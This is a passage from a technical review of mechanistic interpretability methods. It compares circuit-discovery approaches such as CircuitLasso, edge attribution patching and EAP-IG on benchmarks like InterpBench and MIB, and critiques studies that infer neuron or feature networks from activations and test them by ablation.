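Yin and colleagues call the regression a surrogate for the model's computation and use its coefficients only to rank edges. They do not claim that it recovers a causal graph. The theorems that would support such a claim assume that all common causes are recorded, noise is independent and relations are linear, and a transformer meets none of these conditions. Because the network is deterministic, the part of H that the regression fails to predict cannot be noise. Yin and colleagues interpret it as linearisation error, the gap between what the network computes and its best linear approximation.

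They also argue that a real dependency will nearly always produce a nonzero coefficient, and that the penalty leaves a "useful and conservative map" of the strongest ones. The second claim is doubtful. In the earlier example, where c = max(0, a) and b is a noisy copy of max(0, a), b enters the lasso before a, so a strong enough penalty keeps the false edge from b to c and deletes the real one from a to c.

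### Gradient approximations to patching

The two rival methods estimate what patching would show without doing it edge by edge. GPT-2 small, an early language model that interpretability researchers often study, has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and neuron blocks, and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace all these runs with two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes the slope of the model's loss at the current activations and assumes that it stays the same all the way to the patched value. For an edge from u to v, the estimated effect is

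$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is the output of u on the prompt of interest, $z'_u$ is its output on a contrasting prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to v's input.

The assumption fails when the loss is flat at the starting point. Suppose the loss is max(0, z − 1), and patching moves z from 0 to 3. The loss rises by 2, but its slope at 0 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) fixes this with a variant called EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several blends of the two prompts, a technique known as integrated gradients. With five steps, the blends put z at 2.4, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6 and 0. The slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

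Neither method reproduces patching exactly. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in patching scores and tended to be about twice as large. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings at the bottom of the network, which changes every activation at once, whereas patching changes one edge. Even so, Hanna and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, higher than EAP's on every task. Circuits built from exact patching scores still reproduced the model's behaviour clearly better than EAP-IG circuits on two of the six tasks.

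### Building transformers with a known circuit

The models in the comparison come from *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits. Each of 85 of them is based on a short program, such as one that computes a running proportion. The Tracr compiler can turn such a program directly into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, which makes the result a poor model of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new transformer to imitate each compiled one.

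They first assigned each step of the program to an attention head or neuron block in the new transformer. Training then rewarded the model for three things:

- It had to give the right output.
- Patching an assigned component had to change the output as it would in the program.
- Patching an unassigned component had to leave the output unchanged.

The 16 main models were trained until they passed all the patching tests on held-out inputs. Their weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained transformer.

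The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), a standard task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Yin and colleagues call this the real case, but the model is a six-layer transformer that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 small.

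Yin and colleagues scored methods on these models by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one has to add, delete or reverse to turn the inferred graph into the true one. Layer order rules out reversed edges, so the distance is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones. If the true graph is a→b→c, a graph with an extra edge from a to c has a distance of 1, and an empty graph has a distance of 2.

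### Results on 17 tasks

Yin and colleagues ran each method three times on the 16 main program models and the IOI model. They also tested a nonlinear version of CircuitLasso that replaces the linear predictions with more flexible functions. The last three columns of the table sum the results over the 16 program models only. Edge counts can be fractional because they are averages over three runs.

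| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Mean distance, 16 program models | Real edges found, of 53 | False edges drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 2.35 | 22.7 | 7.0 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s | 2.06 | not reported | not reported |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 2.19 | 26.7 | 8.7 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 3.08 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
| Empty graph | – | – | 3.31 | 0 | 0 |

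The 16 program models have 53 edges in total, so a method that drew no edges would have an average distance of 3.31, almost as low as EAP's. Linear CircuitLasso reduces this distance by less than a third. On the nine models with two edges, linear CircuitLasso found one edge in seven cases and none in the other two. On one model with three edges, all three methods whose errors Yin and colleagues broke down missed every real edge and drew two false ones.

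Linear CircuitLasso's average distance from the true circuit was the same as EAP-IG's on 12 of the 16 program models and larger on the other four. The averages also imply that on the IOI model EAP had a distance of about 12, compared with 15 or 16 for the other methods. EAP, the simplest approximation to patching, therefore did best on the one task modelled on language, but a single model is too little evidence for any conclusion.

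Missed edges make up 81% of linear CircuitLasso's errors on the program models, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. Yin and colleagues consider this a reasonable tradeoff because they think false edges generally cause more trouble than missed ones. Which error is worse depends on how the graph is used. If a researcher uses it to choose which edges to patch, a false edge wastes one run of the model, while a missed edge never gets tested. A looser penalty would presumably find more real edges and more false ones, but we can't tell from a single distance how quickly the false ones would accumulate.

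### How much the comparison can support

Yin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and do not claim that the methods are statistically equivalent. Testing whether they are equivalent would require more circuits rather than repeated runs, because the distance did not vary between runs on 11 of the 16 program models.

Both competing methods approximate interventions, so the result does not show that recordings are as good as actual patching. Gupta and colleagues provide an indirect comparison by testing ACDC, which patches edges and removes those with little effect. They found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG on the same 16 program models. They infer that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but with so few models, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. They also noticed that the gradients in these models were very small, which could explain why plain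 EAP did badly.

The way the InterpBench models were built probably favours CircuitLasso. According to Gupta and colleagues, the third training objective makes the unassigned components constant across the task's inputs, and a constant unit cannot produce a false edge. In a natural network, many units vary with a circuit without being part of it, and distinguishing them from the real causes is the hardest part of the problem. Also, each InterpBench model performs only one task, whereas a language model performs thousands with the same units.

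The choice of prompts also helps CircuitLasso. It pools the ordinary prompts with the contrasting prompts that EAP uses, so although it never alters an activation, its data contain variation that the benchmark's designers introduced to isolate the task. Arbitrary text would give the same regression less of this variation.

The known circuits are themselves slightly uncertain. Replacing the activations of components outside them with activations from other inputs, or with the average, has almost no effect on the output. But when Gupta and colleagues set those components to zero, the output sometimes changed, and in one model the typical component outside the circuit changed it on 75% of inputs. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely correct, though they note that many researchers consider replacement by zero unreliable.

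Structural Hamming distance also weights every edge equally, but Hanna and colleagues find that in GPT-2 small the edge from the input to the first neuron block is often essential. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category share 58% of their combined components. The category circuit recovers 61% of the performance on capitals, but the capitals circuit recovers only 20% of the performance on categories. Two graphs at the same distance from the true graph could differ just as much in how well they explain the model.

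The speed advantage might not carry over to larger models. CircuitLasso's computation grows roughly with the square of the number of recorded units, while EAP-IG's grows with prompt length. Yin and colleagues derive conditions under which CircuitLasso is guaranteed to need less computation. For a 12-layer model with 24 recorded locations and a solver tolerance of one in a million, prompts must exceed about 320 tokens to meet these conditions, far longer than an IOI sentence. The formula counts only one gradient step for EAP-IG. With the usual five, the threshold would fall to about 64 tokens.

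### SAE features in GPT-2

Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features in GPT-2 small, where no circuit is known. They recorded 32,768 features in each of 12 layers on 8,551 sentences from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, and regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer. Two neighbouring layers have more than a billion possible edges, too many to patch individually. But each regression has nearly four times as many predictors as samples, so without a penalty, many different sets of coefficients could fit the data perfectly. The choice of edges therefore depends heavily on the penalty.

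The final step uses the last layer's features to predict whether a sentence is grammatical. Linguists supplied the labels, so the graph ends in a classifier that Yin and colleagues trained, not in GPT-2's own next-word predictions. The classifier labelled 72.8% of new sentences correctly. A version penalized so strongly that almost nothing remained of its coefficients still reached 69.1%, which leaves little behaviour for a circuit to explain.

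To interpret the features, Yin and colleagues looked at which words activated them and then changed those words. One feature in layer 12 had an activation of 1.35 at "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry", which fell to 0 when they replaced the word with "him". They traced its edges backwards and found a series of features for words ending in "-self" in layers 8 to 11. This part of the graph is plausible because the residual stream carries information from each layer to the next.

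The graph also contains an edge to the same "-self" feature from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. In the sentence about "himself", for example, the "-self" feature is active only at "himself", which comes before "hungry". Since attention never reads from later tokens, nothing computed at "hungry" could have influenced the feature at "himself". Averaging over tokens discards their order, so the regression's input shows only that both features were active in the same sentence. Recording the activations at each token separately would let a researcher rule out such edges.

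Yin and colleagues also describe an edge from a "food" feature to the "hunger/thirst" feature as running against causation, because people usually feel hungry before they eat. But the order of events in the world has no bearing on which feature influences which in the network. A model could well compute "hunger" partly from a mention of food. Neither edge can be judged by its meaning alone, and patching would test both more directly.

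Yin and colleagues checked their circuits by ablation. They measured faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when only the circuit's features remain (ideally 1), and completeness, which is how much survives when those features are removed (ideally 0). When they ablated features in GPT-2 itself, their circuits scored about as well as those from SHIFT, an intervention-based method that Samuel Marks and colleagues developed. This supports the choice of features but does not test the edges between them.

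For the edges, Yin and colleagues set individual coefficients in the fitted regression to zero and found that a small subset accounted for most of its predictions. This measures which edges matter to the regression, so a false edge with a large coefficient would look important even if patching it in GPT-2 had no effect.

### Removing a bias with SHIFT and with regression

SHIFT, short for spurious human-interpretable feature trimming, removes unwanted information from a classifier. It uses activation patching to find the SAE features that affect the classifier's output, then ablates the ones a person judges to carry the unwanted information. Yin and colleagues replaced the patching step with a lasso regression and compared the two versions on a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women.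 The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, the largest of the three language models they used. Accuracy in the worst group is the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession where it did worst. "Retrained" means they trained the classifier again after removing the gender features. The runtimes leave out the time a person spent reading features.

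| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 70.8% | 23.4% | – |
| SHIFT | 77.1% | 67.9% | 908 s |
| CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 69.8% | 107 s |
| SHIFT, retrained | 96.0% | 90.3% | 1,056 s |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 96.9% | 91.5% | 125 s |
| Sparse linear probe | 95.0% | 91.0% | not reported |

Regression was more than eight times as fast as SHIFT and slightly more accurate. However, it predicted the profession label from the features of a single layer, so it did not involve any connection between two internal units. Yin and colleagues present the test as a demonstration of usefulness, not as an experiment on circuits, and attribute the small gain in accuracy to how they edited the features. Either retrained method did only slightly better than the sparse linear probe, an ordinary classifier on a few SAE features with the irrelevant ones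 set to zero.

### MIB and full-scale language models

Yin and colleagues report no results for CircuitLasso on MIB, a benchmark that tests circuit-finding methods on ordinary language models. In Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and the tasks include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. With no known circuit to compare against, the benchmark scores each circuit C by its faithfulness:

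$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the difference between the logits of two competing answers, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched from a contrasting prompt. To compute m(C), one patches everything outside the circuit. A circuit that behaves like the model has f = 1. Each method must supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The main score, circuit-model distance, is the average gap between f and 1 across these sizes, so lower is better. A second score, the performance ratio, is the area under f and is higher for circuits that favour the right answer.

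EAP-IG did best on average. Of the methods tested, information flow routes was the most similar to CircuitLasso. It uses recorded activations without interventions, and draws an edge when one component's output closely resembles another component's input. Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a small InterpBench-style IOI model with a known circuit, where they scored each method by the probability that it ranks a real edge above a false one.

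| Method | Known circuit, higher is better | 11 pairs of language model and task, mean circuit-model distance, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes, the observational method, tied with EAP-IG on the known circuit. On ordinary language models, it was only a little better than random, and on three of the 11 pairs it was worse than random. A good result on a small transformer with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence of a good result on a language model, and this applies to CircuitLasso too. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because MIB scores circuits by patching, which favours methods that approximate patching. CircuitLasso might also do better because a regression holds other variables fixed, while information flow routes scores connections by similarity without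 doing so.

Exact edge patching nearly matched the whole model on IOI in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02, but its distance on the same task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. On the known circuit it scored 0.28, below random. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and they point out that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

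A shared task later in 2025 invited other researchers to improve on these results. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the entries in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit part, and all eight score edges or paths by interventions, gradients or learned masks. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised the performance ratio on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43.

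Another team noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score can be positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. They recomputed the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded edges whose sign was unstable. With this filter and two other changes to edge selection, they beat EAP-IG's performance ratio on seven of the nine model-task pairs they entered. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit-model distance rose from 0.14 to 0.45. Because the team made all three changes at once, Arad and colleagues can only suggest that removing unstable edges helped. The filter can also be expected to discard some real connections, because a connection through an exclusive-or can have an unstable sign.

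## Activation maps checked by ablation in trained networks

Yin and colleagues ablated the SAE features that CircuitLasso had selected in GPT-2, and the results supported the choice of features but not the edges between them. Several other groups have also drawn a map from recorded activations and then intervened in the same trained network. Most of these experiments ablate units, which tests whether the units on the map matter to the network's behaviour but not whether the edges between them are real.

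Suppose units a and b, in different layers of a language model, are both 1 when the prompt mentions China and 0 otherwise. Each adds its activation to the score for "Beijing", and neither influences the other. Their correlation is 1, so a map based on correlations has an edge from a to b. Ablating both lowers the score from 2 to 0. But the score would fall just as far if a did influence b, so we can't infer from this result whether the edge is real. To test the edge, we would have to ablate a alone and check whether b changes.

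### Information about a message

Most of the inference methods score pairs of units by how their activations depend on each other. M-information flow instead measures what an edge carries about a chosen variable, M, called the message. In a brain experiment, M might be the picture the subject is looking at. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020) introduced the measure in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*. They wanted to trace a message through a network without gaps, so they required that a message cannot vanish from every edge at one step and reappear later.

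An edge can help carry the message M even if its signal alone shares no mutual information with M. For example, let M and Z be independent fair bits, with one edge carrying their exclusive-or, M⊕Z, and another carrying Z. Neither signal alone shares any information with M, but a node that receives both can recover M. Under the simplest definition, in which an edge carries the message if its signal shares mutual information with M, the message would therefore vanish and then reappear.

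Holding Z fixed solves this problem, because M⊕Z then provides a full bit about M. But it is harder to say what to hold fixed in general. If three edges carry M⊕Z₁⊕Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, no edge provides any information about M until both of the others are held fixed. Yet holding every other edge fixed can hide the message again. If two edges both carry M⊕Z, neither adds anything once the other is known. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore count an edge E as carrying information about M if at least one set $\mathcal{E}'$ of other edges at the same step gives

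$$I\big(M;\,X(E)\mid X(\mathcal{E}')\big) > 0$$

where X is the signal on an edge or set of edges. The set can be empty, so ordinary dependence counts too.

By this definition, the edge carrying Z also carries information about M, even though Z came from a random source. That makes sense if a later node combines Z with M⊕Z. However, a second copy of Z sent to another part of the network would also count, even if nothing there used it. M-information flow measures the information available on an edge, which may be more than the network uses. Calculating it exactly also takes a lot of computation, because n other edges form 2ⁿ possible sets to hold fixed.

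### Pruning edges in small classifiers

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether this measure predicts the effects of interventions. They trained small classifiers on biased data and tracked two messages, the correct label and a protected attribute (such as sex) that ideally would not affect the output. If the measure works, deleting edges that carry a lot of information about the protected attribute should make the output depend on it less.

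All of a neuron's outgoing edges carry the same activation, so they scored neurons first. The score of a neuron V is the most information it provides about M, whichever set V′ of neurons in the same layer one holds fixed. To score an edge, they multiplied the neuron's score by the size of the edge's weight, w:

$$F_M(V)=\max_{V'} I\big(M;X(V)\mid X(V')\big), \qquad F_M(E)=|w|\,F_M(V)$$

They describe the weighting as heuristic. It also means that the edge score doesn't come from recordings alone.

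To estimate the information, they trained a separate classifier to predict the message from the activations. For a balanced yes-or-no message, an accuracy of p implies at least 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. An accuracy of 75% implies at least 0.19 bits. Each conditional value is the difference between two such lower bounds, so it could be too high or too low.

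Venkatesh and colleagues point out that the score can fail in both directions. One neuron may carry a lot of information about the attribute without affecting the output, so removing it changes nothing, while another may carry none but control whether another signal gets through. For example, let M be a fair bit, W be 0 or −2 with equal probability, and the output be max(0, M + W). The output shares 0.31 bits with M. W has no M-information flow, but setting it to 0 makes the output equal to M and raises the shared information to 1 bit.

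They trained 100 copies of each of four kinds of network, starting from different random weights. One classified synthetic data using three inputs and three hidden neurons. Two others, with one and two hidden layers of three neurons, used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The largest, with five hidden layers of six neurons, separated handwritten fours and nines from fives and eights, and its protected attribute was whether the digit was odd or even. In each network, they deleted one edge at a time and recorded the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the output reveals about the protected attribute.

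The table gives the correlation between an edge's score and the change in accuracy, then in bias, after deleting the edge. A negative value means that deleting higher-scoring edges tended to cause larger drops.

| Edges deleted | Synthetic data | Census, smaller network | Census, larger network | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden | −0.35, −0.47 | −0.77, −0.52 | −0.57, −0.62 | not scored |
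| Hidden to hidden | – | – | −0.51, −0.48 | −0.19 to −0.02, −0.09 to +0.03 |
| Hidden to output | −0.20, −0.03 | −0.11, −0.18 | −0.04, −0.10 | +0.03, +0.12 |

Correlations were strongest for edges that leave the inputs, where the score partly reflects which input features are biased. For edges between two hidden neurons, the score was moderately predictive in the larger census network but explained less than 4% of the variance in the digit network. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that deleting any single edge in a network of that size is unlikely to change the output much.

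They don't report correlations for weight size alone, which would be a useful comparison. Deleting an edge with a large weight changes the next neuron's input more, whatever information the edge carries, so weight size could explain part of the result.

They also tried to reduce bias while preserving accuracy. They ranked neurons and edges by how much information each carried about the protected attribute relative to the label, and gradually weakened those at the top. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. Weakening the lowest-ranked ones instead raised bias. On the smaller census network, weakening the same number of neurons or edges at random gave results in between, so the ranking was better than chance. But on the census data, weakening whole neurons worked better than weakening individual edges, even when both changed the same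 number of edges, so much of the benefit may come from choosing the right neurons.

These experiments did intervene on edges, but the edges were already known from the weights. The experiments used the score to rank those edges by their importance to the output, not to infer which neurons influence each other.

### Modules of SAE features

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, inferred edges between SAE features in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave it short prompts that combine a concept with a relation, such as China with capital city. In the country prompts, three completed examples about other countries came first. They built a map for each prompt as follows:

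1. In every layer, select the features with the five highest activations at each token.
2. Draw an edge between two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each group of features that remain connected as a module.

A correlation above 0.9 is weaker evidence here than it sounds, because such a prompt has only about 30 tokens and the features are sparse. If two features are active only at the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever the size of their activations. If four features in one layer and five in the next are active only at the word "China", the method draws all 20 possible edges between them. Some of these edges may be real, but we can't tell which from the correlations.

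Deng and colleagues then ablated each module and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Usually only two or three modules per prompt had a large effect. When asked for the capital of China, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. With the China module ablated, its top answers were Madrid (39%) and Warsaw (10%), which are capitals of other countries. With the capital-city module ablated, the top answers were "the" (12%) and "China" (7%).

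They also tried to steer the model from one concept or relation to another, using prompts with new wording and no examples. For instance, they ablated the China module, amplified the Nigeria module, and checked whether the model answered a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. The table shows how often this steering worked.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
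| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes, such as past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The baseline used only the most effective feature for each concept and relation to steer the model. On country facts, this worked 83%, 83% and 75% of the time. The full modules did better, but they also changed more features, so the baseline isn't matched for size. A set of equally active features chosen at random would be a better control.

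Most modules were fairly specific. Ablating the country modules left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. The verb modules were an exception, since ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%.

Deng and colleagues selected or combined modules by hand for each task, based partly on which ones had the largest effects when ablated. Steering was still a fair test of the selected modules because it used new prompts. It doesn't show how often a module found from activations alone would matter, and the ablations suggest that most would not.

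Once the modules are chosen, these ablation and steering results don't depend on the edges inside them. Ablating a module sets all its features to zero, however the map connects them. The edges affect the results only by determining which features form a module. A simpler rule, such as grouping all sparse features that are active only at the word "China", might produce nearly the same modules.

### Functional networks of neurons

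Neuroscientists often look for groups of brain regions that are active together, which they call functional networks. One method for finding them is independent component analysis (ICA), which treats the recordings as a mixture of hidden signals and looks for signals that are as independent of each other as possible:

$$X = AS$$

X contains the recordings, S contains the hidden signals, and A gives the strength of each signal in each neuron. The neurons where a given signal is strong form a functional network.

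Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied ICA to three language models in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*. They used the values that each layer's neuron block adds to the residual stream, which gives 9,216 "neurons" in GPT-2. They extracted ten networks, masked all the neurons in them, and tested copies of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned for each task. As a control, they masked 15% of all neurons at random.

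| Task | No masking | Random 15% masked | Ten networks masked (under 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 86.1% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 91.6% | 90.8% | 54.4% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD, F1 score) | 34.0% | 31.5% | 13.4% |

The random control masked more than seven times as many neurons and did far less damage, so the number of masked neurons can't explain the result. But some networks mattered much more than others. When Liu and colleagues masked one network at a time on the news task, accuracy fell to 57.5% for a network of 36 neurons but only to 84.7% for a network of 72. For six of the ten networks, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, so being part of a functional network did not reliably indicate that a neuron mattered.

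The networks also overlap. On the news task, their sizes add up to 366 neurons, or 4% of the total, but Liu and colleagues report that all ten together contain less than 2%. A few shared neurons could therefore cause much of the damage. For example, neurons with unusually large outputs might appear in several networks and also be damaging to remove. Masking other neurons with equally large outputs would help test this explanation.

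In the two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B, masking ten networks did even more damage. Qwen's accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 84.4% to 0. Guessing would be right about half the time on this two-answer task, so a score of 0 suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. Liu and colleagues confirm that masking severely damaged its ability to write coherent text. The masked neurons were clearly needed to produce text, but this is not evidence that they do anything specific to sentiment. The main results for these two models also lack a random control.

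Liu and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the neurons in the extracted networks and masking all the others. On the news task, GPT-2 reached 84.6% accuracy, close to its normal level, with 830 neurons from 128 networks. Extracting more networks did not always raise accuracy. On a grammar task, accuracy was 77.8% with the 2,109 neurons from 256 networks but 60.9% with the 1,409 neurons from 512.

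ICA groups neurons but does not infer edges between them. Two neurons can share a signal because one influences the other, because an earlier unit feeds both, or because both respond to the same words. Masking the whole group has the same effect in all three cases.

### Hubs in a correlation graph

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, built graphs from the correlations between all pairs of neurons in a layer while a model read texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens. None of these edges can be an effective connection within a single pass, because each joins two neurons in the same layer.

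The graphs nevertheless contained information about the model's performance. Zheng and colleagues trained simple predictors to estimate perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In three small models, predictors that used the correlations explained 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 39% to 43% for those that used activations. The comparison is uneven because a layer of 768 neurons has nearly 295,000 distinct correlations. It also doesn't show that the model uses the correlations, because the text affects both the correlations and the perplexity.

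To test whether highly connected neurons matter, researchers set 1% of the neurons in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models to zero at every token. In the largest model, which has 5,120 neurons per layer, this removed about 51. They then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Removing either the most active neurons or the most connected ones (hubs) lowered it by at least 20%. Removing hubs lowered it more in every model, by 45.4% in the smallest and 69.8% in the largest.

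The comparison with the most active neurons suggests that activation size alone does not explain the importance of hubs. The increase with model size is less informative. If the drops are relative to each model's original accuracy, larger models may show larger drops only because they started further above chance. A relative drop of 69.8% would take a model from 80% to 24%, which is about what it would get by guessing among four answers.

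Some hubs could also arise from a single unusual token. Suppose two neurons vary independently with a variance of 1 over 999 tokens, but both have an activation of 100 at the first token. Their correlation over all 1,000 tokens is 0.91. Any group of neurons that spike together at one token would therefore look densely connected. An easy check would be to recompute the correlations without that token.

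Zheng and colleagues also removed the least connected neurons from a middle layer. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing 10% of the layer's neurons this way lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and removing 25% lowered it by 11.73%. With 25% removed, accuracy was still over 51%, compared with 30% when they chose the neurons using Wanda, an established pruning method. The number of connections therefore seems useful for identifying which neurons matter.

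In this study, the edges determined which neurons were removed. However, the experiment tests only how many strong connections each neuron has. Many graphs with different edges would give the same count for each neuron as this one, so a correct ranking of neurons doesn't show which graph is right.

### Redundancy and synergy between attention heads

Information decomposition asks how two sources, X₁ and X₂, share the information they provide about a target, Y. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide that information into four parts:

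$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundant information (Red) about Y is available from either source, unique information (Un) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. If Y is a fair bit and both sources are copies of it, there is 1 bit of redundancy. If the sources are independent fair bits and Y is their exclusive-or, there is 1 bit of synergy.

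Mutual information provides only three equations for these four unknowns, so we need a further rule. A common choice is to set the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y), but this can give odd results. If the sources are independent bits and Y is the pair of them, each source provides its own bit, so we would expect 2 bits of unique information. The rule instead gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas caution that the rule, though standard for Gaussian variables, may be unsuitable for others.

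Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used information decomposition to study attention heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead studied experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses only some of at each token. They had each model generate 100 tokens per prompt and recorded the length of every head's output vector at every token. For each pair of heads, they measured the synergy and redundancy in how the heads' current activity predicted their joint future activity. They ranked the heads by average synergy relative to average redundancy. Middle layers were mostly synergistic, while early and late layers were mostly redundant. The researchers call the synergistic part the model's core.

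A time series makes more sense here than it would for a single pass, because the models were generating text. But recording only the length of a head's output vector discards its direction, which carries much of the content, so two very different outputs of the same length look identical.

The synergy measure is also open to doubt. Riedl and Rosas report that the study used the rule of the smaller value, and the target is the joint future of both heads, much like the pair of bits in the example. Two heads that each predict only their own future could therefore add to the synergy score. The score still depends on the rule even though the study's version of the method divides up the future as well as the present.

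Scoring pairs can miss synergy between three or more heads. For example, if three heads carry the signals M⊕Z₁⊕Z₂, Z₁ and Z₂, no pair provides information about M. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the study covers only pairwise synergy and explain that a complete decomposition becomes intractable with six or more sources. Their paper is otherwise favourable to the study, but Rosas is an author of both, so it is not independent support.

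Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues intervened on the units in three ways:

- **Ablation.** They removed units one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how far the model's output moved from the original. In all four models they tested, it moved further than when they removed units in random order.
- **Noise.** They added noise to the weights of a quarter of the units and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter, less when it was in random units, and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.
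- **Further training.** In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they updated only half of the heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the most synergistic half gave better results on MATH than updating a random half, by about 1.4 standard deviations, or the most redundant half, by about 5. With supervised training, the choice made no significant difference. They ran each version five times.

Synergy varies with depth, which complicates the interpretation of these results. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model. If the middle layers matter more for some other reason, choosing heads by depth alone would produce similar results. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show whether synergy matters beyond depth.

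Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the small effect of disturbing redundant heads to the robustness that redundancy provides. This would explain why a model can lose one redundant head, since other heads carry the same information. But they disturbed a quarter of the heads at once, which may well have included many of the backups. The effect could also be small because those heads contribute little to solving mathematics problems.

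To test whether two particular heads work together or back each other up, we could ablate them separately and then together. Let d₁ and d₂ be the drops in performance from ablating each head alone, and d₁₂ the drop from ablating both. Their interaction is

$$d_{12}-d_1-d_2$$

If the two heads contribute independently and each adds 1 to the score, the drops are 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction is 0. If either head alone is enough, the drops are 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is +1. If both heads are necessary, the drops are 1, 1 and 1, and the interaction is −1. Pairs with high redundancy should therefore tend to have positive interactions, and pairs with high synergy should tend to have negative ones.

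Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also treated the pairwise scores as edges in a graph, and found that the synergy graph had shorter routes between heads while the redundancy graph had more distinct clusters. The three interventions did not measure these pairwise interactions, because they acted on groups of heads and would have given the same results for any graph that ranked the heads in the same order.

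### How to test the edges

Testing an inferred edge means changing its source and measuring its target, so one run can test all the edges that leave the same source. In the example with four features in one layer and five in the next, ablating the four one at a time would test all 20 edges in four runs per prompt.

The appropriate test depends on what an edge or group on the map represents.

| Study | Edge or group on the map | Intervention | Test of the connections |
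|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and colleagues | known weights, ranked by information | deleted single edges and weakened neurons | delete an edge and record the next neuron as well as the output |
| Deng and colleagues | correlation between adjacent layers | ablated or amplified whole modules | ablate one feature and record the next layer |
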